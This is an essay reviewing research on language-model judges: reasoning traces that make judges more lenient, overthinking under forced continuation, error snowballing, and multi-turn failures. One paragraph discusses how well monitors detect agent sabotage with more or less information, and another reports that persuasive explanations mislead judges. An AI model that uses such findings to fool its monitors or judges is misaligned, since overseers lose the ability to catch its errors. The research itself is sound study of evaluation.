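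Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) give some support to this explanation in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's full solutions. To compare the solvers fairly, they used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once to measure how often judges caught wrong solutions. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Another language model searched the solutions for obvious faults, such as self-contradictions, and found fewer in those by stronger solvers.

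Unlike the judges in the study by Tu and colleagues, these judges wrote out their own reasoning before giving a verdict, so giving a verdict immediately can't be the whole cause of the problem. Using a larger judge didn't help much either. On solutions by strong models, GPT-4o improved answer selection only slightly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did.

The fall from 68% to 17% may be slightly exaggerated. An answer key is more likely to be wrong when a strong model disagrees with it than when a weak model does, so some of the accepted "errors" could have been correct. Zhou and colleagues used a second check to reduce such grading mistakes. But their judges always saw the solutions, so the study doesn't show how accurate the judges would have been with only the final answers.

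### Fluent text, false statements and their position

To find out what in a trace affects the verdict, Tu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the beginning or end of Qwen3-8B's traces on Natural Questions. For example, they added that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and that adults typically have 206 bones. They left the answers unchanged, and 44.8% of the answers were correct.

| Judge | Accepted with no trace | With original trace | With true facts at the start | With true facts at the end |
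|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Tu and colleagues attribute the drop to broken fluency, because the inserted facts are true but interrupt the reasoning. The facts are also irrelevant, though, and a judge might reasonably distrust a model that begins its answer to a trivia question by discussing the human skeleton. The test therefore can't separate the effect of broken fluency from the effect of signs that the model is confused. It does show that a few harmless sentences can strongly affect a verdict. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted so few answers that it must have rejected at least 97% of the right ones.

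The facts generally had a larger effect at the start of the trace than at the end. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader who notices an early problem and distrusts everything after it, whereas a late one leaves the earlier steps intact.

They then made the inserted facts false, for example by saying that the Earth orbits the Sun in 100 days. With false facts at the start, Qwen3-8B accepted 47.6% of the answers instead of 61%, but more false statements didn't always lead to more rejections. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 18.4% with no false statements to 7.8% in the third version, then rose to 23.4% in the last, which was supposed to be entirely false. However, the last version printed in the study's appendix has one fewer false statement than the third, because it correctly names the Pacific as the largest ocean again. That may be a misprint, but it makes the comparison hard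 to interpret.

These tests report only how many answers each judge accepted, not whether the extra rejections were mainly of wrong answers. The results therefore can't distinguish a judge that became more accurate from one that only became stricter.

### A lower bar for acceptance

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, designed a test to separate these two possibilities. They showed medical scans, charts and other pictures to 14 judges that can read images. Each picture came with a question and an answer, with or without an explanation. The main set contains 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers and explanations.

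Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the right ones. When they saw the reasoning trace that went with each answer, they rejected 28.6% of the wrong answers and 11.7% of the right ones. Average accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more right answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught fell by nearly 14 points. A short justification written afterwards had almost the same effect as the reasoning trace.

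The researchers analysed this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the judge accepts the answer if the impression is strong enough. The impressions of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. Let R be recall, F the false-positive rate, and z(p) the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it. Then

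d′ = z(R) − z(F)

c = ½ [z(R) + z(F)]

The distance between the two curves is d′, so a judge with a higher d′ is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge's threshold for accepting an answer is measured by c, which is zero when the judge favours neither verdict and negative when it leans towards acceptance.

At the average rates above, c falls from −0.46 without explanations to −0.88 with traces, while d′ rises only from about 0.5 to 0.6. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge separately and found the same pattern. The shift towards acceptance was clear, but the small rise in average d′ could be due to chance. Despite this rise, balanced accuracy fell by about one point on the average rates, because the judges were already too lenient before they saw any explanation and became more so.

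The Natural Questions results look less favourable under the same formulas. With Qwen3-8B's traces, d′ fell for all ten judges, though for some the change is too small to mean much. It fell even for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 1.49 to 1.40, although that judge's balanced accuracy rose. DeepSeek-V3.1 had been too willing to accept answers (c = −0.62), and the traces moved its threshold almost exactly to neutral. A developer might have achieved the same improvement by telling it to be stricter. Claude's threshold became too strict, moving from −0.37 to 0.64.

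Two controls suggest that the explanations in the picture tests made judges more lenient only because they supported the particular answer. Vacuous explanations, which sounded like explanations but contained nothing about the question, made the judges slightly stricter. When the researchers attached a trace from a different question on a similar subject, all 14 judges became much stricter, rejecting 30.7 percentage points more of the right answers. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar rise in false complaints when they gave a judge the wrong passages.

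Making the explanations more persuasive had little additional effect on the judges. Cai and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite the explanations using 41 persuasion techniques, including threats. With these versions, judges rejected wrong answers less often, by 12.5 points on average, about the same drop as with the plain justification. Across the techniques, the persuasiveness of the language did not correlate with how much it affected the judges. An honest model that clearly justifies a wrong answer could therefore mislead a judge about as much as a model that is trying to persuade the judge.

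Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations for wrong answers. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers, but only 77% when those answers came with persuasive explanations. Explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the researchers asked the judges to reason before their verdict.

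The newer commercial judges were generally less affected, and two of them rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little. When GPT-5.6 Luna saw the traces, it rejected more wrong answers (34.4%, up from 28.1%) and slightly fewer right ones (21.4%, down from 22.6%). That is evidence that some models can use a trace well, but on a separate set of pictures, explanations made even Luna more lenient. The main set was also hard for these judges, which could themselves answer only 52.1% of its questions. A judge that can check answers more reliably may have less need to rely on the explanation.

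People respond to model-written arguments in a similar way. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Arguments for an answer raised its average rating, arguments against it lowered it, and language models showed much the same pattern. A judge that reads only the trace of the model under review normally sees arguments for that model's answer and not arguments against it.

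*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studies how much people trust a model when its reasoning contains errors. Readers who noticed an error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as readers of flawless reasoning did. Omissions were the hardest errors to spot. A missing step leaves no statement to contradict, so language-model judges may also struggle to spot omissions.

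### Checking the trace or checking the answer

A judge that examines a trace carefully can still misjudge the answer, because flawed reasoning sometimes leads to a right result. In tests on school arithmetic, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that 31.6% of the right answers to the hardest problems came with invalid traces, even though the model had learned from valid ones. A judge that rejected every answer with an invalid trace would reject nearly a third of the right answers to those problems. This could explain some of the cases in which strong judges rejected right answers after reading the reasoning, although Tu and colleagues didn't check how many of those traces were flawed.

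Single judges also do poorly at finding flaws in long traces, even when they are among the strongest models available, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). Tu and colleagues point out that checking a trace can demand more than checking an answer, because the judge must verify every step and how the steps connect. A judge that can't tell whether the answer is right may have little chance of doing this well.

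For some tasks, the judge doesn't need the trace. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) describes a model that was asked for the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33 and answered 27 instead of 3. A judge can find this error by doing the calculation itself, without seeing the model's work. The trace also shows that the model wrote that 1024 leaves a remainder of 29, when it leaves 1, which helps someone who wants to repair the solution. But the model made at least one other mistake, because carrying the 29 through correctly would have given 21, so a judge that stopped at the first error would still not know how the model reached 27.

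Evidence on monitors, the judges that watch AI agents for misbehaviour, is mixed. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (2026) found that current monitors often perform better with less information. But OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring an agent's reasoning was substantially more effective in almost every setting than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. This may be because an agent's reasoning is better evidence of what it was trying to do than of whether its answer is right.

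## Can a judge think for too long?

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict is usually more accurate than the same judge answering at once, especially when checking mathematics or code. But reasoning can also go on too long, which researchers call overthinking. Overthinking is harmful when it turns a right answer into a wrong one; otherwise it only wastes computation. Most evidence of harmful overthinking comes from models solving problems, often after researchers forced them to keep reasoning, and there is much less evidence of it in judges.

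### Judging with and without reasoning

Some models let a developer switch reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the same judge with and without it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a test in which the judge reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The judges saw every pair in both orders. The table gives their accuracy without and then with reasoning.

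| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

Each model's accuracy rose by about 10 points on average. The largest model gained 10.5 points and used 1.82 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used about eight times as much.

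Reasoning did little to improve accuracy on safety judgements. A written list of criteria worked much better, raising the 1.7B judge's accuracy to 84.5% and the 4B judge's to 95.3% without any reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgements depend on a specific policy, and a judge can't work out somebody else's policy by thinking about it. The criteria didn't help the smallest judge, whose accuracy fell to 44.0%.

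Reasoning also made the 4B judge less sensitive to distractors. In one test, the researchers added a random remark about one of the assistants, saying, for example, that he volunteers at an animal shelter. The judge's verdicts stayed the same in 89.2% of cases without reasoning and 93.8% with it. This agrees with the experiments on pseudo-words, in which a little reasoning made models much steadier.

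*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and two similar collections. Reasoning again helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. A judge can check a calculation by reasoning, but it usually can't deduce a fact it doesn't know.

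When Zhang and colleagues read individual cases, they found that reasoning helped if the verdict depended on explicitly checking something, such as an intermediate step. It made no difference if the better response was obvious, and it did harm when the judge brought in considerations unrelated to the task. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often judges make that mistake.

Stronger judges may depend less on writing out their reasons. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare every pair of six answers to each of 650 questions. They showed each pair in both orders to check whether the judge preferred the same answer whichever came first. In the main experiments, the judges explained each comparison before giving a verdict. The researchers then repeated the comparisons and asked for the verdict alone.

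Without explanations, most judges became less consistent. When all six answers came from one model and were hard to tell apart, Qwen3-30B scored 52% worse on the measure of inconsistency, but some strong judges, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed about the same or improved. In a separate test, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high made it somewhat more consistent.

However, a judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that declared every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless. Feng and colleagues found that more consistent judges tended to make fewer errors on two other tests (rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89). But those correlations are across different models, so they don't establish that an instruction that makes one judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

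They also tried a longer kind of deliberation, in which several copies of one model debated before reaching a verdict. For Qwen3-4B, debate raised the share of inconsistent pairs from 13% to 33% on the easier comparisons and from 39% to 65% on the harder ones. For Qwen3-30B, it raised the share from 18% to 26% on the easier comparisons but lowered it from 65% to 52% on the harder ones. More discussion doesn't always make verdicts more consistent, although a debate differs from one judge reasoning alone because each copy reads the others' arguments.

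With recent models, changing the amount of reasoning can make almost no difference to a judge's accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models judge exam answers, with 18,000 verdicts at each setting. The judges were right 96.5% of the time at medium effort, the default, and 96.4% at low effort. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy fell by one percentage point, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 0.6. On the 47 answers where the judges disagreed most, changing the effort flipped 13.5% of verdicts, but accuracy stayed at about 64%, so about as many verdicts must have become right as became wrong.

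These judges could see the verified answer, so they mostly had to compare two answers, and reasoning could improve little. Reasoning might help much more if a judge had to check a proof without a reference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff didn't test judges with no reasoning or at the highest effort, so their result can't rule out harm from very long deliberation.

A judge's accuracy may depend on what it has to write as well as how much. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required a citation for each complaint, the judge's false complaints fell by about a seventh. This may be because the judge had to look for evidence before complaining, which an instruction to think for longer doesn't require.

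### Forcing a model to continue

Researchers who study problem solving have made models reason for much longer. A reasoning model normally writes a special marker when it has finished thinking, then gives its answer. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) replaced this marker with the word "Wait" so that the model kept thinking. They repeated this several times on the same problem.

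On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. Accuracy then fell to 70.3% when the average reached 15,980 tokens, or roughly 12,000 words. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same rise and fall, as did tests on harder mathematics.

All three models were small and had learned to reason by imitating a larger one. Forcing them to continue may also have put them in a situation their training didn't prepare them for. Repeatedly adding "Wait" after a model has finished a calculation may signal that its answer was wrong. The experiment shows that these models can reason themselves out of right answers when forced to continue, but not that they would do so if left to stop on their own.

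Larger models lost much less accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to test two models with 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Reasoning tokens | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

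Extra reasoning first raised R1-32B's accuracy by 27.6 points and then lowered it by 0.9, or about half a problem out of 60. On GPQA's 198 graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000. Going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens would mainly waste computation.

Zhou and colleagues also examined 80 cases in which R1-32B changed a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, it reached the correct total of 220 after 4,000 tokens, then decided it might have counted some cases twice and changed the answer to 198. In 16 cases it tried another method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10 its text had deteriorated.

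These examples are more useful than the study's totals, which contradict one another. Zhou and colleagues count every change in the model's answers from a given length up to 16,000 tokens. Starting later cannot increase the count, but the published number of right answers lost grows from 31 to 83 as the starting point moves later. They also report that from 12,000 tokens onwards the model lost a right answer 79 times and gained one 24 times, which on 60 problems would have cut accuracy by far more than 0.9 points. Their claim that harmful changes outnumber helpful ones after about 7,000 tokens is based on the same counts, and accuracy was still rising at that length.

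### Longer reasoning about details that don't matter

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes even strong models less accurate, an effect they call inverse scaling. In the simplest task, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, reads irrelevant mathematical statements or computer code, and must say how many fruits there are (always two).

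In some tests, the researchers asked the model for a certain amount of reasoning. In others, they let it choose how long to reason and compared its shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The results differed between model families.

| Model | Mathematical distractors, length requested | Mathematical distractors, length chosen by the model | Code distractors, length requested |
|---|---|---|---|
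| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% |
| OpenAI o3 | Stable | Slight fall | Rose, from a lower starting point |
| DeepSeek R1 | No comparable fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors | Little change |

The reasoning traces suggest how this happened. The models began with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the details as though they had to use everything in the prompt. A judge could easily do the same when given a long article in which a single sentence settles the claim.

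Although o3 resisted the distractors, it had trouble when Gema and colleagues worded the trivial question like a famous paradox, and its accuracy rose as they added distractors. They suggest that the familiar wording led o3 to treat the question as a complicated problem, until the added text made the wording harder to recognize. If so, a judge might similarly overcomplicate an easy question that resembles a hard one.

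In another task, the models predicted students' grades from several facts about them. When they reasoned for longer, some models gave less weight to the facts that mattered and more to facts that only sounded relevant. The participant in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment who connected Robert's short relationships with his grades made a similar mistake. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected the problem. Longer reasoning also made all the models less accurate on logic puzzles with many interlocking clues.

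Gema and colleagues built these tasks to provoke failures, so the results don't show how common the problem is. The models did not lose accuracy with longer reasoning on several standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K and the GSM-IC problems, which contain irrelevant sentences. Ghosal and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy on GSM8K, but they used far smaller models and prevented them from stopping.

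Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 all date from the first half of 2025, and newer models may behave differently. For the recent judges of exam answers, extra reasoning was mostly wasteful. In the pseudo-word experiments, high effort helped no more than medium effort on GPT-5.4's worst cases. But neither experiment used tasks designed to provoke overthinking, so they can't show that newer models no longer have the problem.

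### Long because the question was hard

In ordinary use, a model's longest reasoning traces are often its least accurate, but their length may not have caused the errors. Hard questions make a model write more and also make it more likely to be wrong. In the following invented example, longer reasoning helps on both easy and hard questions.

| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 81 right of 90 | 10 right of 10 |
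| Hard questions | 4 right of 10 | 45 right of 90 |
| All questions | 85 right of 100 | 55 right of 100 |

Long reasoning raised accuracy by 10 points on each kind of question. It appears to lower accuracy by 30 points in the bottom row only because nearly all the long traces belong to hard questions.

Gema and colleagues avoided this problem by taking five answers to each question and ranking them by length. Every question then contributes one answer to each rank, so harder questions can't explain why R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. The mistakes may still have caused the extra length, since a model that makes a mistake in its reasoning may need longer to reach any conclusion.

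Forcing the length of a model's reasoning shows the direction of cause and effect, because the researcher decides when the model stops. But the result then applies to reasoning that the model wouldn't have produced by itself. Zhou and colleagues tried to answer this objection with 312 attempts in which R1-32B wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being forced to. Its accuracy was 52.1% between 8,000 and 10,000 tokens and 47.3% between 12,000 and 16,000. With forced reasoning, it was 52.4% and 48.2%, and they conclude that forcing did not create the effect. The similarity isn't strong evidence, however, because the longest unforced attempts probably came from harder problems, and the length of the forced attempts didn't depend on difficulty in the same way.

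If a judge's reasoning traces are long because the cases are hard, a long trace is a useful sign that the verdict deserves a second look, but cutting the trace short would make the verdict worse. Cutting it short would help only if the extra reasoning itself caused errors.

### How extra reasoning could do harm

The wider scope that Zhang and colleagues describe could affect a judge even if every step of its reasoning were fairly reliable. Each additional consideration is another chance to find a real fault, but also another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose that whenever a judge considers some aspect of an acceptable response, it wrongly finds fault 5% of the time, independently of the other aspects. After k aspects, its false-positive rate is

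F = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

Suppose also that a faulty response has one fault, which the judge always recognizes if it considers the aspect containing it. The judge starts with the aspects most likely to contain the fault, so each further aspect is less likely to contain it. If the judge misses the fault, it may still flag the response for the wrong reason, at the same rate F.

| Aspects considered | Chance of reaching the real fault | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
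|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 66% | 14% | 0.76 |
| 8 | 80% | 87% | 34% | 0.77 |
| 20 | 90% | 96% | 64% | 0.66 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how balanced accuracy can rise and then fall while recall keeps rising. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a long list of constraint types, which similarly raised both its recall and its false-positive rate. The calculation assumes that the judge acts on every doubt. A judge that weighed its doubts against each other, or checked them, could consider twenty aspects without rejecting most acceptable responses.

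Ghosal and colleagues propose a different cause, which is that longer reasoning makes a model's answers more variable. They imagine the possible answers as points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with spread σ, centred at a distance d from the right answer. The reward for an answer is another bell curve, with spread τ, centred on the right answer. The average reward is then

1/√(2π(σ² + τ²)) · exp(−d² / (2(σ² + τ²)))

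If the model's answers are clustered tightly away from the right one, extra spread lets a few of them land near it. With too much spread, most land far away. The average reward is highest when σ² + τ² = d². For example, with d = 3 and τ = 1, the average reward is about 0.010 when σ is 0.5, 0.081 when σ is 2.8, and 0.038 when σ is 10. If the answers are centred on the right one, any extra spread lowers the average reward.

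Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gain from longer reasoning is an illusion, because the model is only guessing more widely. They sampled several answers after each "Wait" and found that the 1.5B model's answers became more varied, slowly at first and then sharply. But their calculation assumes that reasoning never moves the centre of the distribution of answers towards the right answer, which is what useful reasoning would do. The greater variety could also result from the model's confusion rather than cause its errors.

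The explanation fits a judge with two possible verdicts less well. Suppose the judge is right a share A of the time, and longer reasoning turns a random share v of its verdicts into coin flips. Its accuracy becomes

A − v(A − 0.5)

Random variation lowers the accuracy of any better-than-chance judge from the start, so it could explain why a judge's accuracy falls but not why it rises first. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the reasoning tasks from 77.1% to 96.1%, so it must have improved the judgements themselves.

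A judge can also lose accuracy by reconsidering, even if it corrects its mistakes far more readily than it abandons right verdicts. Suppose that in one more round of review it corrects a share a of its wrong verdicts and abandons a share b of its right ones. Accuracy changes from A to

A(1 − b) + (1 − A)a

If a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, a judge that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 69%, because it has many mistakes to correct, while one that starts at 90% falls to 88.5%, because it has few mistakes left and many right verdicts to lose. The round leaves accuracy unchanged when A = a/(a + b), here about 86%. Longer deliberation should therefore start to reduce accuracy sooner on easy cases than on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues report this pattern on a set of 500 mathematics problems, where accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

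If a and b stayed the same in every round, accuracy would move steadily towards 86% and remain there. It could not rise and then fall, as it did for the models that read "Wait" over and over. Later rounds must therefore be worse than earlier ones. One reason could be that the model corrects its simple slips first, so that most remaining errors are ones it can't recognize. It may also become more willing to abandon a right answer as its doubts accumulate. (If an early mistake becomes a premise for everything after it, more rounds may never correct it.)

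### Judges and analysis paralysis

People have long used "analysis paralysis" to describe considering a decision for so long that they never make it. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues applied the term to AI agents that keep planning when they should act. An agent repairing a program, for instance, might write pages predicting what a change would do instead of making the change and running the program. It then gets no feedback on whether its plan was sound.

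Most judges aren't in this position, because all the information they will get about the case is already in their input or training. They don't miss any feedback by thinking for longer, and they return a verdict whenever they stop. When longer reasoning leads a judge to replace a right verdict with a wrong one, the problem is nearly the opposite of paralysis, since the judge had already reached a decision and then changed it.

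The comparison fits better when a judge can use tools. A judge that can run the code under review, or search for the passage behind a claim, may instead spend thousands of tokens predicting what it would find. Those predictions come from the same knowledge that left it unsure. Literal paralysis is also possible if the developer limits the length of the reasoning, because a judge can reach the limit before it gives a verdict. Someone then has to decide how to count the missing verdict, and treating it as an acceptance or a rejection would change the judge's measured error rates even though its judgement hasn't changed.

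## How does an early mistake grow into a wrong verdict?

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. If a judge miscopies a figure in its second sentence, the wrong figure becomes part of its input for the rest of its reasoning, and nothing marks it as less reliable than the source. Recent reasoning models recover from many such mistakes, though less reliably when the mistake comes early or the case is hard for them. A wrong verdict can also cause damage elsewhere if another system acts on it.

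Training helps to explain why a model builds on its mistakes. Models first learn to predict how existing texts continue, and a text that makes a claim usually goes on to support it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration, using three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then defended with further false claims. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognized 87%, so the models often had the knowledge to reject what they had said. A judge that gives its verdict before its reasons may also defend a wrong verdict with false claims.

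### Errors that don't affect each other

The more steps a judge's reasoning has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake, even if no mistake makes another more likely. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of going wrong, independently, and the judge never corrects its mistakes. If p is the chance that one step is right, the chance that all t steps are right is pᵗ. With p = 0.98, that is 82% for 10 steps and 36% for 50.

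Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find how many steps a model can complete with a given chance s of making no mistake:

H = ln s / ln p

If a model has a 98% chance of getting each step right, it has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without a mistake. At 99%, the number rises to about 69, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of reasoning that the model can complete with the same chance of success.

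Real models don't fit these assumptions, because one error can raise the chance of the next. Suppose the first error raises the chance of a mistake at every later step from 2% to 10%. The chance of 50 flawless steps is still 36%, because the error rate rises only after the first error. But the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5. A judge can often reach the right verdict despite one error, for example by missing one fault in a response but finding another, but this is less likely after several errors.

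Correction has the opposite effect, and even a modest amount of it can keep reasoning on track most of the time. Suppose that sound reasoning goes wrong at 2% of steps, and that reasoning which has gone wrong recovers at 10% of steps. After 50 steps, it has an 83% chance of being on track, compared with 36% if it could never recover.

### More mistakes after seeing mistakes

To test whether errors lead to more errors, Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple task. A dictionary assigned each of several common words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

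The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so only new mistakes counted against it.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct but less accurate when it contained errors, so the errors lowered their accuracy, not the length of the conversation. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong sums resembles a prompt that gives wrong sums as examples, and larger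 models are better at continuing a pattern.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training these models to succeed at a task may weaken their tendency to continue whatever came before. They also suggest that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns may help, because the model then reasons about each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not prevent self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results, and the reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

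Self-conditioning may also affect agents on more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed attempts and estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was a mistake. A judge that grades many responses in one conversation would also see its earlier verdicts, but adding numbers is too different from judging to show how much those verdicts would affect later ones.

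### Answers given too soon

A model can also make its first mistake by answering before it has enough information. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that reads the whole problem can work out the answer, five hours. In the split version, a simulated user reveals at most one fact per message, and a model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours.

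Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and school arithmetic, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 lost about as much as the other models.

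The models' reliability fell more than their capability. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared each model's better and worse runs. The score at the 90th percentile fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. They found that models often offered a full solution too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on those wrong attempts even after receiving the real details.

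In another test, the user repeated every fact in a single message at the end of the split conversation. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 90.9% it scored when the same list of facts was the only message. It had all the information in both cases, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier conversation, which included the model's own premature answers.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models misunderstand what the user wants rather than lose any underlying ability, and report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding greatly reduces the loss in performance. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a wrong guess about an unstated detail is also a misunderstanding of the user. Most judges avoid the problem because they receive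 all their material in one message, but a judge that follows an agent's work as it happens is exposed to it and may form a view of the first few actions before it learns what they were for.

### A wrong first step

When a model reasons alone, a mistake in its first attempt is especially hard to undo. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt problems from the AIME mathematics competition 64 times each. They treated everything before the word "Alternatively" as the model's first step and checked what answer it would give if it stopped there. When that answer was wrong, the accuracy of the final answer was 40% lower on average. The gap appeared on both easier and harder problems, so difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it.

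To test cause and effect directly, they also took a model's correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and put the rest at the start of a new attempt. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. This change cut the 7B model's final accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% and Qwen3-8B's from 71.4% to 37.0%.

These differences exaggerate the damage because the model used for comparison was given most of a correct solution. Liao and colleagues made a fairer comparison using 53 competition problems, which models attempted either from scratch or after a faulty first step. Most models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points, or two to six problems, though the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. The researchers kept only faulty steps from which two smaller models had failed to recover, so a typical faulty step might do less harm.

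A wrong first step matters partly because later steps reuse what it produced. *FoE* (2026), whose title stands for "forest of errors", traces how a single wrong value, assumption or rule can lead to several further errors, each of which can lead to more. It reports that a model's first solution tends to contain fewer errors than the alternatives it tries afterwards. If so, a judge that starts badly can't count on its later attempts to be better. (When a judge reads another model's finished trace, the position of a flaw has a less settled effect: Tu and colleagues found that inserted facts mattered more at the start, but *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) found that late errors lowered quality scores more.)

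### How often models recover

Newer models are better at locating a mistake in a chain of reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) used a test in which a model must find the first wrong step. On multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 found it 44% of the time and o3 91%. On word sorting, the figures were 35% and 64.3%.

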